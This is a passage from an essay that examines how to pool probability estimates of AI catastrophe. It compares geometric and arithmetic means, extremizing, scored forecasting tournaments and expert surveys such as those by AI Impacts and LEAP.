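Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no part in the contest, showed that betting at the geometric mean of odds can lead you to turn down good bets. Suppose you win if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, which you consider equally likely. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and your credence should be the average, 25%. A bet that gains $80 if you win and loses $20 if you don't is then worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a 9% chance of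 winning. At 9%, the same bet would lose $11 on average, so you would turn it down.

Most worlds can still be safer than the average. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 3% or 33%. The four possible worlds have risks of 0.09%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 10.9%. Three of the four have a risk below 1%, but their average, which is the credence, is 3.24%. Similarly, Bates's claim that we probably live in a low-risk world is compatible with a credence several times higher than 1.6%.

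### The defence that the simulation pools people

In replies to critics, Bates defended the geometric mean of odds as a reasonable default for combining different people's forecasts, partly because it doesn't treat 99% and 99.99% as almost the same opinion. Bates also accepted that there was a plausible case for the arithmetic mean, and said the distribution mattered more than either mean.

Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, defended the geometric mean more firmly in a comment on Schukraft's announcement. Sevilla cited its record on forecasts of complex events and objected that one alarmed expert among ten can keep the arithmetic mean at or above a tenth of that expert's estimate, whatever the other nine think.

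This is a real defence of the geometric mean as a pooling rule, but it doesn't support the essay's argument as a whole. Bates has to treat the simulated chains as possible worlds to say that we probably live in a world with a risk below 3%, but as forecasters to average them by the geometric mean of odds. If they are worlds, the law of total probability requires the arithmetic mean. If they are forecasters, the fact that half of them give less than 3% describes their opinions, and doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that the risk is that low.

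Like the researcher and the colleague who both said 21%, people can give the same survey answer whether they expect a similar risk in every plausible world or think some plausible worlds are safe and others dangerous. The simulation would produce the same distribution in both cases, even though only the second group thinks that learning more could show that the risk is low.

Another commenter asked whether the respondents' probabilities for the steps must be too high if the true total is 1.6%. Bates agreed that most were wrong, because people had given single numbers and ignored the uncertainty around them. But uncertainty about a probability doesn't lower it, because a person's credence in a step is already an average over the figures they consider possible. If the steps are independent, the person can multiply their credences without further correction.

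Even as a pool of opinion, 1.6% does not seem to represent these respondents' views, since Bates said that almost all of them put the overall risk higher. The geometric mean of odds of their direct answers is 23.2%, but when Bates multiplied each person's six answers and pooled the totals by the same rule, the result was 2.3%. Their answers about the steps therefore implied a much lower risk than their direct answers did. Some may have forgotten to assume that the earlier steps had happened, and so counted the same reason for optimism several times.

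A few low answers also have a large effect. Ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one step a probability below 10%, and one of them did so for four steps. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the simulation's geometric mean rose from 1.6% to around 7%.

### Mixing one person's steps with another's

Sevilla thought the way the simulation combines answers was a bigger problem than the choice of mean. Multiplying Alice's answer for the first step by Bob's for the second assumes that their answers are unrelated, so that being right about one step is no sign of being right about the next.

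Suppose one person gives each of six steps a probability of 10%, and another gives each 99%. Multiplying each person's six probabilities gives totals of 0.0001% and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation instead picks each step's probability at random from the two people, 63 of the 64 possible combinations include at least one 10% step, so their totals are below 10%. The average over all 64 is 2.6%. The table compares this example with the survey.

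| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, own answers kept together | 47% | 0.4% |
| Two people, answers mixed | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Survey, own answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Survey, answers mixed | 9.65% | 1.6% |

Whether mixing is reasonable depends on why people differ. Two people who give 10% and 99% on every step probably have different theories of AI. If the first step happens, the person at 99% should get about ten times the other's weight on the second under Raiffa's reweighting, but the simulation still chooses between them with equal probability. It therefore treats the steps as independent, although the theorems showed that linear pooling normally does not preserve independence.

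Mixing can be defended if people's answers are correlated for bad reasons. A gloomy temperament might raise all six of a person's answers without any evidence, and mixing would dilute its effect. But the answers might also be correlated because the steps themselves are. For example, if AI improves faster than anyone expects, it could be both harder to make safe and harder to stop.

Bates accepted that this was the strongest objection to the method, but thought the results would hold despite it. The respondents' answers were more correlated than chance would produce, and most of the correlations involved the step about how hard safe systems are to build. Merging related steps, which reduced the number from six to four, made very low risks somewhat rarer but hardly changed the geometric mean. Bates also considered the difference between 1.6% and 2.3% small for a question on which people disagree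 by a factor of ten or more.

That is fair for the geometric mean, but mixing different people's answers has a larger effect on the arithmetic mean. Keeping each person's answers together raises that mean from 9.65% to 17.3%, slightly above the Future Fund's own 15%. Someone who gives each respondent's view an equal chance of being right would therefore have no reason to lower the fund's estimate. Sevilla would also keep each person's answers together, but would pool the totals by the geometric mean of odds, which gives the 2.3%. He also doubted that such a survey was strong evidence about the risk.

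### Why the method suits the Fermi paradox better

Bates took the method and the title from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. The paradox is that plausible estimates imply many alien civilisations, yet nobody has seen any sign of one. Researchers make these estimates by multiplying factors such as the number of planets that could support life and the chance that life arises on one of them. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord repeatedly drew a random value for each factor from the published estimates. They argued that researchers had calculated the average number of civilisations when they should have asked how likely it is that any others exist.

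Bates explains the difference with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. Suppose God flips a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average number of civilisations is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone, so we shouldn't be surprised to find no aliens.

The average in that example is misleading because it is a number of civilisations, while the question is about a probability. The 50% chance that we are alone is the arithmetic mean of 0% in one world and 100% in the other, so the Fermi argument uses the law of total probability. In Bates's simulation, the figure for each world is already the probability of a catastrophe, so the arithmetic mean over worlds answers the question directly. An expected number of civilisations can be high even when there is a high chance that there are none, but an expected probability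 of catastrophe is just the probability of catastrophe. Ted Sanders, another entrant in the successor contest, drew this contrast in a comment on Schukraft's announcement.

The inputs also differ. Estimates of some factors in the Fermi calculation range over many orders of magnitude, so a single very low value can imply that we are alone in the galaxy. Bates acknowledges that the range is probably narrower for AI, where most respondents gave every step a probability of at least 10%.

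### What the distribution can show

The simulation is more useful for finding out which steps matter most. Bates compared the chains with a total risk below 3% to those above 35%. The answers about incentives to build AGI were nearly the same in both groups, so research on incentives would do little to show whether we live in a low-risk or high-risk world. The answers differed much more on whether AGI that gains great power would disempower humanity. Bates concludes that studying whether people could contain such a system would be more informative than studying any other step.

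The survey averages support this choice. The experts and the full group differ most on this step, which the experts put at 75.9% and the full group at 57.0%. Bates overstates its effect by attributing almost all of the difference in their total risk to it. Putting the experts' figure for this step into the full group's chain raises the product from 18.7% to 24.9%, a little over half the way to the experts' 29.6%.

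The spread of risks can matter for a decision even when the average is known. Bates gives the example of buying a house in a neighbourhood where houses have, on average, a 10% chance of catching fire each year. If a bad electrician wired some of them, the risk might be 50% in those houses and 1% in the rest. The buyer should then find out who wired the house before paying for expensive insurance.

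However, this only works if the split between high and low risk follows a fact that somebody can discover. Rheingans-Yoo points out that a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball from a series of urns can be described as an even chance of a 1% or a 19% risk, or as a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk. Both descriptions can be correct, depending on which draw one looks at first. It also matters whether people can change the fact that determines the risk. Three-quarters of experts might think safe AI is almost impossible to build, while a quarter think it is easy. Who is right might depend on a fixed fact about the technology, in which case safety work might achieve little, or on whether careless developers can get hold of AGI, which governments could influence. The survey answers would be the same in either case.

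The claim that we probably live in a low-risk world is also less secure than the comparison of steps. About half of the simulated chains fall below 3% when Bates uses all 42 respondents. That share drops to 35–40% when Bates uses only the experts, or uses Carlsmith's and his reviewers' estimates adjusted to the contest's question. If the share is 35–40%, we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is above 3%.

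The structure of the chain also affects the result. Six steps at 50% each give a 1.6% risk if all of them must happen for a catastrophe, but the risk is 98.4% if humanity needs six things to go right, each with a 50% chance. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a related criticism of models that treat safety as a series of layers. He argues that someone with no idea how likely each layer is to fail should put the risk higher than it first appears, because of how the layers depend on one another. Bates tested shorter versions of Carlsmith's chain, but none with several separate routes to catastrophe, and left that kind of uncertainty for a later essay.

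## Tests on forecasts that have been scored

Forecasters have answered thousands of questions about elections, wars and technology, and the outcomes are now known. Researchers can apply each pooling rule to those forecasts and see which would have done best. They usually measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. On ordinary questions, averaging log-odds usually beats averaging probabilities, and extremizing often improves the result further. It is much less clear that either finding applies to AI catastrophe.

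### Why the average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of two calibrated forecasters' probabilities is never calibrated, unless the two always agree or one gets all the weight.

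In Neyman's coin example, the two people who watch separate flips are each calibrated. But when both give a 67% chance of heads on the next flip, it lands heads 75% of the time, and when both say 33%, it lands heads 25% of the time.

The general proof for two equally weighted forecasters is short. Let p and q be their forecasts, m the average of the two, and y the outcome, which is 1 or 0. On the occasions when the first forecaster says 30%, y averages 0.3, so over all occasions the average of p × y equals the average of p². The same goes for q. If m were calibrated too, the average of m × y would equal the average of m². Instead,

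average of (m × y) − average of m² = average of (p − q)²/4,

which is zero only if p and q are always the same. The difference is positive because outcomes vary more than the averaged forecasts do. The averages are therefore too close to the overall rate at which the events happen.

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits a related result to Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), and one for forecasts of quantities to Hora (2004). To correct the linear pool, Ranjan and Gneiting adjust it with a flexible curve fitted to past outcomes. They tried this on simulated data and on rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service and a statistical model. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) likewise recommends moving a weighted average away from the overall rate.

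We have no past outcomes for AI catastrophe from which to estimate the overall rate or the curve used to correct an average. So even if everyone who publishes a p(doom) were calibrated, we would know that their average needed correcting, but not whether to raise or lower it.

### Geopolitical questions

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which teams forecast world events. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) uses data from the winning team's first year. The team had recruited 1,973 forecasters and asked them 102 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 1, 2012. The average question was open for 56 days.

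The researchers took 80 questions with two possible answers and looked for the extremizing factor that would have given the lowest Brier score. The factor multiplies the log-odds, which is the same as raising the odds to that power. For each question, they split the forecasters into a more expert and a less expert half, based on self-ratings.

| Group and pooling rule | Best exponent | Brier score before | Brier score after | Reduction |
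|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 | 21% |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 | 9% |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 | 29% |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 | 17% |

Before extremizing, the medians beat the means and the more expert half beat the less expert half. After extremizing, both rankings reverse. The ranking of simple rules can therefore depend on whether the pooled figure is then extremized.

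Both means and medians needed extremizing because forecasters had separate evidence. Baron and colleagues argue that the means needed more of it because they are also distorted by random error near the ends of the scale. Suppose the best estimate of a risk is 1%, but half the group overstates the odds by a factor of ten and the other half understates them by the same factor. Their answers are 9.2% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 4.6%, while averaging the log-odds gives 1%.

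This is a serious argument against the linear pool for small risks, and the theorems about pooling don't address it, because they assume each number is exactly what its author believes. How much it matters for AI depends on why people disagree. Someone who hesitates between typing 0.1% and 1% adds this kind of noise. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, however, disagree about how AI works and what people will do with it, so averaging their log-odds doesn't cancel a random error.

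The improvements in the table are probably too large, since Baron and colleagues chose the exponents and measured the gains on the same questions. They also left out two questions. One had been a near miss, and the other seemed misleading and had an average forecast on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing does the most harm when the average is on the wrong side. If a group's mean is 20%, an exponent of 2.43 lowers it to 3.3%. The squared error then falls from 0.04 to 0.001 if the event doesn't happen, but rises from 0.64 to 0.93 if it does. Extremizing therefore reduces the average error only if events that the group puts at 20% happen less than about 12% of the time.

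Baron and colleagues call their results illustrative and mention later cases where the best exponent was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

Other studies of scored forecasts found similar results. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a rule on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The rule averages the log-odds and multiplies the result by a single fitted number. It beat several widely used alternatives, and averaging log-odds without the multiplication still did better than the arithmetic mean or the median. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner and colleagues (2014) corrected each person's forecasts for over- or underconfidence before averaging the log-odds. This lowered the Brier score by 26.7% compared with simple averaging and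 gave a better forecast on 86% of the questions.

### Metaculus questions

Jaime Sevilla compared pooling rules on 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events in science, politics and technology. The table shows some of the results, all of which give more weight to recent forecasts. The log penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score does.

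| Rule | Brier score | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Same, extremized by 1.55 from 50% | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Same, extremized by about 1.73 from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Same, extremized by about 1.73 from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Always forecasting 36% | 0.230 | 0.652 |

Sevilla chose the factor of 1.55 because it fitted these questions well. The factor of about 1.73 is better evidence for extremizing because it comes from a theoretical result by Neyman and Roughgarden rather than the data. The best reference point was 36%, the share of questions that resolved as "yes". This agrees with the theory that one should extremize away from a prior, which is not automatically 50%. However, Sevilla could know this share only after the questions had resolved.

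Giving recent forecasts more weight improved accuracy more than changing the type of mean did. It lowered the arithmetic mean's Brier score by 0.016, while replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean of odds lowered the score by 0.006. In a collection of p(doom) estimates that includes remarks from both 2011 and 2026, the age of the estimates may therefore matter more than the choice of mean.

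A large extremizing factor did not transfer well to Metaculus. One reader of Sevilla's work tested a factor of 2.5 on 847 of the site's questions, which is close to the factors Baron and colleagues had fitted to means. The Brier score improved slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115, but the log penalty worsened from 0.370 to 0.386. The reader thought that Metaculus forecasters had been underconfident in earlier years and had since improved, which would leave less for extremizing to correct. If so, a factor fitted to a community's forecasts can become too large for that community within a few years.

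### AI progress in the 2022 tournament

The most relevant scored forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose design Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about threats to humanity and about nearer-term events that might show who forecasts well. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

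Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
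| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Extremizing away from 50% would have made all eight forecasts worse, because each was below 50% and every event happened. Even Sevilla's modest factor of 1.55 would have lowered the experts' 8.6% for the Olympiad to 2.5%, and the superforecasters' 2.3% to 0.3%. This is a small test, because all four results came from the same period of rapid progress in language models and are closer to one independent result than to four. But it is the only test here that concerns AI.

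The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies, so they weren't simply sceptical of new technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

Forecasters made a similar error in an earlier experiment. Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmark results between 2021 and 2023, and both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters still guessed too low.

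Across all 38 questions, experts working in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individuals did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The medians showed weak signs of beating the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm.

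The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change would do equally well on human extinction in every year before it happened. Taking medians also couldn't remove an error that most of the group shared, such as the belief that an Olympiad gold medal was many years away.

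### Scoring a forecast of extinction

Suppose an institute collects probabilities of human extinction by 2050 and plans to score them that year. Anyone can calculate the scores only if people survive, and in that case each forecast's squared error is the square of its probability, so the lowest forecast wins regardless of the evidence behind it. The same scoring would favor whichever pooling rule gives the lowest answer. For the three forecasters at 0.1%, 5% and 50%, the arithmetic mean of 18.4% would score 0.034, and the geometric mean of odds, at 3.6%, would score 0.0013. Extremizing the geometric result to 0.7% would improve the score again, and always answering zero would beat every other method.

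They also reward forecasters for reporting a lower risk than they believe. A forecaster who believes the risk is 20% can collect a prize only if humanity survives, and in that case would have earned more by reporting 0%.

Evidence about pooling rules therefore has to come from questions other than extinction. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers of the IARPA tournament asked mostly about events between a month and a year away, and chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. When all the individual forecasts are in that range, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds typically differ by no more than three percentage points. In a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, groups of four answered trivia questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%, and the two rules performed about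 equally well. Results like these can't settle which rule to use when the forecasts run from 0.1% to 50%.

Exponents are even harder to carry over. The next table applies three fitted exponents to a 30% forecast of an ordinary event, the 5% median from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and the LEAP experts' 0.3% for a catastrophe by 2030.

| Forecast before extremizing | Exponent 1.55 | Exponent 1.78 | Exponent 2.34 |
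|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | 18% | 12% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.3% | 0.012% | 0.003% | 0.0001% |

If the original forecast is 30%, the largest exponent gives a result a little over half as high as the smallest one does. At 5%, the results differ by a factor of ten, and at 0.3% by a factor of about a hundred. Extremizing also magnifies any error in the original forecast. With an exponent of 2.34, doubling the odds before extremizing makes the final odds about five times as high.

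The Brier score gives almost no information about which exponent is right for forecasts near zero. If an event doesn't happen, lowering a forecast from 30% to 12% reduces the squared error by 0.076. Lowering it from 0.3% to 0.0001% reduces the squared error by 0.000009, over 8,000 times less. A researcher who searches for the exponent with the best Brier score therefore fits it almost entirely to forecasts in the middle of the range. The exponent's effect on very low forecasts follows from the formula, and few of the questions have tested that effect.

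People who hold separate evidence about ordinary events may also hold separate evidence about AI, which would be a reason to extremize their average forecast. But extremizing also requires a reference point, a probability to push the average away from. On Metaculus, 50% was a tolerable reference point because over a third of the questions resolved as "yes". Nothing comparable supports using 50% for AI catastrophe.

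### Whether forecasting skill is general

Scored questions can also be used to find out who forecasts well, so that we can trust those people about extinction. There is evidence that skill lasts. In *An IRT forecasting model*, Budescu, Lewis and colleagues estimated people's skill from three years of the geopolitical tournament, allowing for the difficulty of the questions each person had answered, and these estimates predicted accuracy in the fourth year. If skill comes from general habits, such as checking how often similar things have happened and revising forecasts when news arrives, it might well extend to questions that nobody can score.

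Participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of each long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of the group was not consistently more or less worried than the rest. Neither side of the AI debate can therefore cite the tournament as proof that better forecasters share its view. An organiser who weighted people by their scores would also have no reason to expect a better estimate of extinction risk.

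Skill may still matter, because the check could have missed a real correlation. Scores based on 38 questions are noisy, which makes real correlations harder to detect. Even if the scores measured skill perfectly, a sample of 169 people would not reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from zero. Most participants were also good forecasters. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. The results give some reason to favor participants' short-term forecasts over the public's, but little reason to favor some participants' long-term forecasts over others'.

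Evidence that skilled generalists beat specialists is also thinner than many people assume. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found surprisingly few studies of the question, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. The paper calls the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% a misconception. The study behind that claim tested the winning team's best method of combining forecasts, so it doesn't show how much better individual forecasters were.

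Accuracy about AI might be a better guide than accuracy in general. The near-zero correlations don't settle this, because they use accuracy on all the questions, including those about hydrogen and carbon capture. The experts gave the AI outcomes two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, and specialists in the tournament were also more pessimistic about AI's long-run risks. Since LEAP's experts think rapid progress makes catastrophe several times more likely, people who underestimated progress have a reason to raise their estimates of the risk. By how much is unclear, because someone can predict benchmark scores correctly and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of the systems.

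Some long-range forecasts can be scored. *Long range subjective probability* uses forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about national borders and nuclear powers, some of which researchers could fully score only in 2022. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly and, unlike AI catastrophe, have known antecedents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* instead proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. The 2022 tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

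## Surveys of experts

Most of the pooled figures in public debate come from surveys. A survey's organiser has to choose which summary of the answers to publish, and that choice alone can change the figure by a factor of three. The survey AI Impacts ran in October 2023 is an example. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published the year before in one of six leading AI conferences or journals.

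### The median and the mean

Of these researchers, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. (The 14.4% in the first section is the mean of another 655 answers, to a version that covered only the next 100 years.)

Both figures are correct. The median is the middle answer, and the mean is the linear pool with equal weights. The mean suits someone who thinks one respondent has the right probability but has no idea which.

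The median doesn't show how worried the more worried half is. If everyone who answered above 5% had said 100%, the median would still be 5%, but the mean would be above 40%. It is also impossible to tell from the mean of 16.2% how many people gave low answers. The less worried half can have contributed at most 2.5 points to it, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%. Neither figure shows the spread: the middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents gave 19% or more.

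The survey's medians also don't add up to 100%. When respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI, academics' medians were 10% for "extremely good" and 5% for "extremely bad", and all five medians totalled only 75%. To avoid this, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report means for the questions about rival scenarios in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), although they report medians for most others.

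The abstract of the 2023 survey reports the share of respondents who saw at least a 10% risk of an outcome as bad as extinction, which ranged from 37.8% to 51.4% depending on the question. It gives neither the median nor the mean. A journalist could use the highest share to write that most AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster, or use the median to write that the typical researcher puts it at 5%. Scher and colleagues used the 38% figure in their draft treaty, while AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) used the median.

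The trend also depends on the question. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the mean probability of extinction or disempowerment rose only slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%, while the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell by about a third, from 14% to 9%.

In July 2025, Katja Grace replied to AlexChalk that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon". In November 2026, Kauk was still using the 2023 answers as the human benchmark for language models. That month Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Nobody can convert that result into a probability of catastrophe, because a researcher who puts the risk at 2% may want to slow down given the stakes, while one who puts it at 30% may oppose slowing down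 if they expect rival countries to carry on.

### Twenty-four risks from one panel

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues poses a different difficulty because it produced 24 pooled figures and no overall one. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. Each published probability of catastrophe is the average number of points experts gave to the top level. If nobody takes additional measures against AI risks, 18 of the 24 averages are at least 10%.

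The top level starts at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage of other kinds. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a trial with six experts, because some risks already cost more than that each year. They left the next level down at $100 million to $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. They acknowledge that small changes to these definitions could push individual risks above or below 10%, so the count of 18 depends partly on where they set the thresholds.

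Saeri and colleagues also write that the averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The study's public web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is less careful. One of its headings says that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%, as if someone had measured it. The page adds that such a probability would be intolerable under most established risk-management frameworks. The frameworks they cite for this are for dams, and engineers can check their estimates against records of past dam failures.

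The table gives the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

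The first interval, 17% to 26%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average, not a range that almost certainly contains the risk itself. Saeri and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly drawing random samples from the experts' answers and measuring how much the average varied. It therefore shows how much the average might have differed with other experts of the same kind. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities answered, an interval this wide implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of more than 25 percentage points. Quadrupling the panel would halve the interval even if no one learned more about AI, and an error shared by the whole panel would not widen it.

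The 24 figures can't be combined into an overall risk either. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%.

If the outcomes overlapped completely, so that every catastrophe on the list also counted under dangerous capabilities, the chance of at least one would be the largest figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues say they did not assess this joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated.

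Some of the overlap comes from how the categories are defined. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons". Much of the harm from competition happens because developers are pushed to release unsafe systems, and that harm can also count under other categories.

Disagreement among the experts also matters. Suppose everyone on a panel considers 18 risks independent, but half the panel gives each risk 20% and the other half gives each 0%. The first half then gives a 98% chance to at least one catastrophe and the second half gives 0%, so the panel's average for the overall risk is 49%. Averaging each risk first, to 10%, and then combining the averages would give 85%. As with LEAP's conditional forecasts, each person's own total is needed before averaging. These totals can't be calculated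 from the Delphi study because experts rated only the risks they knew about, and the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

The same design makes the ranking of risks less reliable. Specialists gave environmental harm a 12% chance of causing catastrophe if people take practical precautions, and gave weapons and cyberattacks the same chance. But 34 panellists claimed expertise in environmental harm and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and specialists may be unusually worried about the risk they chose to study. Overreliance on AI ranked only twentieth for severity when specialists rated it, but eighth when all 272 experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list.

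### Who answers

An audience at Harvard University gave much higher answers than AI researchers to almost the same question. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a public talk there about the book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience on the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the mean beforehand was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the researchers.

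This gap is not due only to who was surveyed. Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the answers. They also had respondents choose from seven ranges instead of filling in a blank, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023.

Another question in the same survey gives better evidence of selection, because other pollsters had used identical wording. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have shifted in two years, but it is hard to explain a rise from 40% to 93% without considering that the audience chose to attend a talk about this danger.

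The event changed the mean less than the choice of audience did. After about an hour of talk, debate and questions, the mean rose by six points to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The newcomers may have learned something or felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Either way, a survey of people who have just heard the same talk provides less independent evidence than its number of respondents suggests.

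Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a similar difference within the field. Three-quarters of its respondents, many of them junior AI professionals, gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes. In the 2023 survey, only 38% of researchers gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. The Epoch AI group's median forecasts of progress on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate, which suggests that its members are knowledgeable about AI.

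Selection can also lower a survey's estimate. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone may avoid or leave careers in building it, so a survey of published researchers could miss some of the most worried people. Kestin and Soares raise this possibility about the 2023 survey.

That survey might also have missed people who had no interest in the subject. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. If the other 85% would have averaged 5%, the mean for the whole group would have been 6.7% instead of 16.2%. If they would have averaged 30%, the mean would have been 28%. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent such a bias by describing the survey only vaguely in the invitations and offering $50 for taking part, and their checks found no sign of a large bias. The true mean is therefore probably not at either extreme, but the low response rate could still have shifted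 the result by much more than the sampling error of about 0.6 points.

Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, and those who had thought little about it gave 5%. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about AI risk may make people more worried, or worried people may spend more time thinking about it. Only the first explanation would be a reason to give more weight to respondents who had thought a lot about the question.

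A person's profession seems to affect their estimate less than whether they sought out the subject. Researchers in industry and academia gave the same median estimate, 5%, in the 2023 survey. Murphy and colleagues recruited LEAP's panel by prominence, from highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists, and found only small differences between these groups' forecasts of AI progress. Even if a panel is balanced by profession, its members could therefore be far more or far less worried than their professions as a whole.

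### Uncertainty and disagreement

A pooled forecast combines people's uncertainty about their own forecasts with their disagreement with one another. Murphy and colleagues measured both in LEAP's first three waves, in which 339 experts forecast quantities such as the share of working hours that AI would assist. For many questions, the experts gave a range as well as a central estimate. Uncertainty within individuals accounted for 49% of the total variation, and disagreement between them accounted for 51%.

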